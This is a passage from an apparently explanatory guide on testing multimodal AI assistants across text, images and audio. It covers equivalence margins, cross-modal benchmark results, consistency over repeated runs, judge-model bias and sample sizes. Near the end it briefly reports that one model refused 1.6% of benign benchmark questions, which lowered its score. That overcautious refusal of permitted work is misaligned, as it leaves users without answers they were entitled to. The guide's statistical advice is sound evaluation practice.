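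If the margin is 5 points, 100 questions are too few, because the 90% interval runs from −4.9 to 6.9 and so extends past the margin. If the company tested 400 questions and got the same proportions (28 solved only as text and 24 only as images), the interval would run from −2.0 to 4.0, which is within the margin, so the test would pass.

A gap can be statistically significant and still fall within an equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well models solve logic puzzles in English and Korean. On 900 matched puzzles, four models showed a significant difference between the languages (McNemar's test), but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points. All 12 models that scored well enough to compare passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

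A wide margin makes the test easy to pass. The company's original 8-point gap has a 90% interval from 4.6 to 11.4 points, so it would count as "equivalent" with a margin of 12. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, therefore recommends fixing the margin beforehand. The margin should depend on how serious a mistake would be. If a model's text score is three points below the level at which a developer would add safeguards, a 5-point margin is too wide to justify skipping the image test.

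### Testing each direction

A suite can vary the form of the answer options as well as the form of the question. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,138 multiple-choice items built from matching text, pictures or video, and sound. In one item, a barking dog appears as a photo, a recording or the words "dog barking". The question is in one modality and the four options are in another. Each item is asked in all six possible directions, for a total of 60,828 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25%.

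| Question → options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision → text | 88.6 | 76.3 | 95.6 |
| Text → vision | 79.8 | 59.6 | 91.8 |
| Audio → text | 71.0 | 62.0 | 92.4 |
| Text → audio | 64.4 | 55.4 | 91.1 |
| Vision → audio | 60.8 | 50.5 | 86.4 |
| Audio → vision | 58.9 | 48.0 | 91.5 |

Both models did best when they had a picture and typed options, which is the format most image benchmarks use. Gemini would have scored 88.6% on such a benchmark, but it scored about 30 points lower when it had to match sounds with pictures.

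To measure the effect of replacing text with audio, the researchers held the other half of the item constant and added up two differences. For Gemini, these are

(60.8 − 88.6) + (58.9 − 79.8) = −48.7.

The result is a sum, so each replacement lowered the score by about 24 points on average. By the same method, replacing vision with audio lowered it by about 17 points, and replacing text with vision lowered it by about 8.

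Some of the score differences between directions may come from the amount of material, since a text question with audio options requires the model to interpret four recordings, while the reverse requires only one. The versions also don't always carry the same information. To identify a film, for example, a model might receive its poster, the sound of its trailer or a plot summary. The score differences therefore reflect both format and content, although people's scores vary less between versions, which suggests that content isn't the main cause.

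The ranking of audio and vision by average score does not hold for every kind of task. With text options, Gemini scored 76.4% from audio and 70.6% from vision on tasks about the order or number of events, but 41.0% from audio and 88.3% from vision on spatial tasks. A suite that tested audio on only one kind of task could therefore rank the modalities in the wrong order.

### Combining several inputs

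Testing each modality separately can't show whether a model can combine them. In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied this with simple logic questions. A model might be given the fact "Bob is curious" and the rule "Curious people are purple", then asked to choose the correct conclusion from four options. The rules were always typed, but a fact could be a typed sentence, synthetic speech or a simple diagram. Four small open models answered 1,000 questions in each condition. The table shows their average accuracy, in per cent.

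| How the facts relate | Diagram only | Speech only | Text only | Spread over all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same fact in each form | 81 | 80 | 96 | 91 |
| A different fact in each, any one sufficient | 86 | 84 | 97 | 99 |
| One useful fact among distractors | 65 | 75 | 94 | 70 |
| Three facts, all necessary | 73 | 82 | 95 | 52 |

An added modality helped when it offered another way to reach the answer. Repeating a typed fact as speech and a diagram lowered accuracy by five or six points. When the models needed three facts to answer, presenting each in a different form lowered accuracy below the level for the weakest single form. Qwen2.5-Omni scored at least 87.5% when all three facts came in any one form, but 49.9% when the forms were mixed.

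The researchers also gave the models speech, a diagram and text containing facts that each led to a different answer. Qwen2.5-Omni followed the speech most often, Baichuan-Omni the diagram, and the other two models the text. The models didn't always favour the form they reasoned from best. Baichuan-Omni usually reasoned much better from text than from diagrams.

All four models are small, and larger ones may combine inputs better, as GPT-5 did on SEAM's network questions. Still, a model could pass separate tests of vision, hearing and reading but fail a task that needs all three. The heating company should therefore include some questions that need two inputs at once. For example, a photo might show the error code while the customer says aloud that she has already restarted the boiler twice, and only someone with both facts would know to send an engineer.

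### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

In a test for dangerous abilities, any success matters, but a customer needs the assistant to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), measured both occasional and consistent success. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times.

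The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. A model succeeded consistently on a family only if it got all four variants right on four runs each. The five models did so on an average of 86% of families, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 92.4%.

The measure is strict. If a model answers a question correctly on c of its six runs, the chance that four runs picked at random are all correct is

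C(c, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. One failure in six runs lowers this to 5/15, or a third. The score for a family multiplies the values for its four questions.

Failures cluster on particular questions, so models pass many more families than the 61% (0.97¹⁶) expected if every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while failures on the other three were rare. A suite therefore needs several variants of each question as well as several runs.

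A judge model attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and a second judge model put the share at 72%. Only 58% of the questions included a picture. The picture and text questions covered different tasks, so comparing their scores doesn't measure a modality gap.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the results describe known weak spots and probably overstate how often models fail in everyday use. People tried only the original question in each family, and only once, so nobody measured how consistently they would answer. They got 90.8% right, and the best models scored higher on a single try.

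### Before recording that an ability is absent

A low score may mean only that the testers used the wrong conditions. In the logic study, accuracy rose substantially when the models first listed all the facts and then reasoned about them in a separate step. The models could already recognise the facts and reason from text, but had trouble doing both at once.

Testers should also vary how the input looks. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same content presented as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. Colour and resolution affected the results even when the models read the words correctly, but the font did not. However, Sun and colleagues found that a handwriting-style font had a large effect, so testers can't assume that any of these choices will leave results unchanged.

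More reasoning is worth trying, but it helps some tasks much more than others. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a higher reasoning setting raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and procedural questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. Tools that enlarge an image or measure a sound may help perception more.

If prompts, formats and tools all fail to bring out an ability, testers can train the model on a few dozen examples and see whether the ability appears on new ones.

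A fair comparison between modalities also requires equal effort on the prompts for each. If testers try ten prompts with images and only one with text, they will probably overstate how well the model handles images compared with text. One way to avoid this is to use 100 of the 400 questions to find the best prompt for each form, then measure the gap on the other 300.

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to succeed occasionally. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n. An assistant that failed to recognise a faulty pump in 100 recordings could therefore succeed on up to about 3% of similar recordings, at the 95% confidence level. The report should state how many attempts the testers made and which prompts, formats, tools and training they tried, because the limit applies only to those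 conditions.

### Scoring images and sound directly

A model that replies in speech or pictures needs tests of the sound or pictures themselves, not only of the words in them. XModBench uses multiple-choice questions whose options can be sounds or pictures, so the answers are easy to mark. But choosing the right sound from four shows only that a model can recognise it, not that it can produce it.

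A program can objectively check some outputs, such as a path through a maze or the voice used in a reply. To judge how calm a voice sounds or how clear a diagram is, testers need people or a judge model that can process the sound or image. Testers should check the judge model against human ratings separately for each form of output.

Otherwise, the judge's mistakes can create a false modality gap. Suppose 60% of an assistant's written replies and 60% of its diagrams are correct. A judge that accepts 98% of correct written replies and 2% of wrong ones will report

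0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 59.6%.

If it accepts 85% of correct diagrams and 10% of wrong ones, it will report

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 55%.

The written replies would seem almost five points better, though the two are equally good. More questions wouldn't fix this, but the testers could correct the scores after measuring how often the judge was wrong.

An evaluation suite should also record refusals in their own category, because even a few can change a score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused only 1.6% of attempts in *Humanity's First Exam*, but these refusals lowered its consistency score by 4.4 points.

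### What to test first

Text, photos and recordings can be used alone or together in seven ways, and with two forms of reply there are 14 conditions. Asking 400 questions five times in each condition would produce 28,000 answers, all for a single prompt and image style. The testers also have to take photos, make recordings and pay people to check the marking, and this work can cost more than running the model.

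The number of questions depends mainly on the smallest gap the testers need to find. Let δ be that gap and d the share of questions they expect to come out differently in the two forms. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap with one run in each form, they need about

n = 7.84 × (d − δ²)/δ²

questions. If d is 18%, as in the worked example, this is 213 questions for an 8-point gap and 874 for a 4-point gap. A pilot with 50 questions could reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more, but that is enough to find a badly broken input. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can do this kind of calculation.

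More comparisons also produce more false positives. XModBench has six directions, which allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 54%. *evalci* corrects for this across all the comparisons a tester makes, including any the tester might otherwise not report.

The heating company should first test the inputs its customers use most and check for mistakes that could hurt someone, such as missing a dangerous flame in a photo. It should then test abilities that depend on sound or pictures alone, because typed scores don't indicate how well the assistant does on those. Matched items are most useful when the typed score is close to a level that would change a decision. The company can postpone testing combinations that few customers use and whose failure would do little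 harm.

Evaluators can reuse many of the questions on later versions of the assistant, as long as the questions don't end up in its training data. Li and colleagues recommend keeping some items confidential and replacing them from time to time. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. They published whole families of related questions, so no public question is a close variant of a private one.
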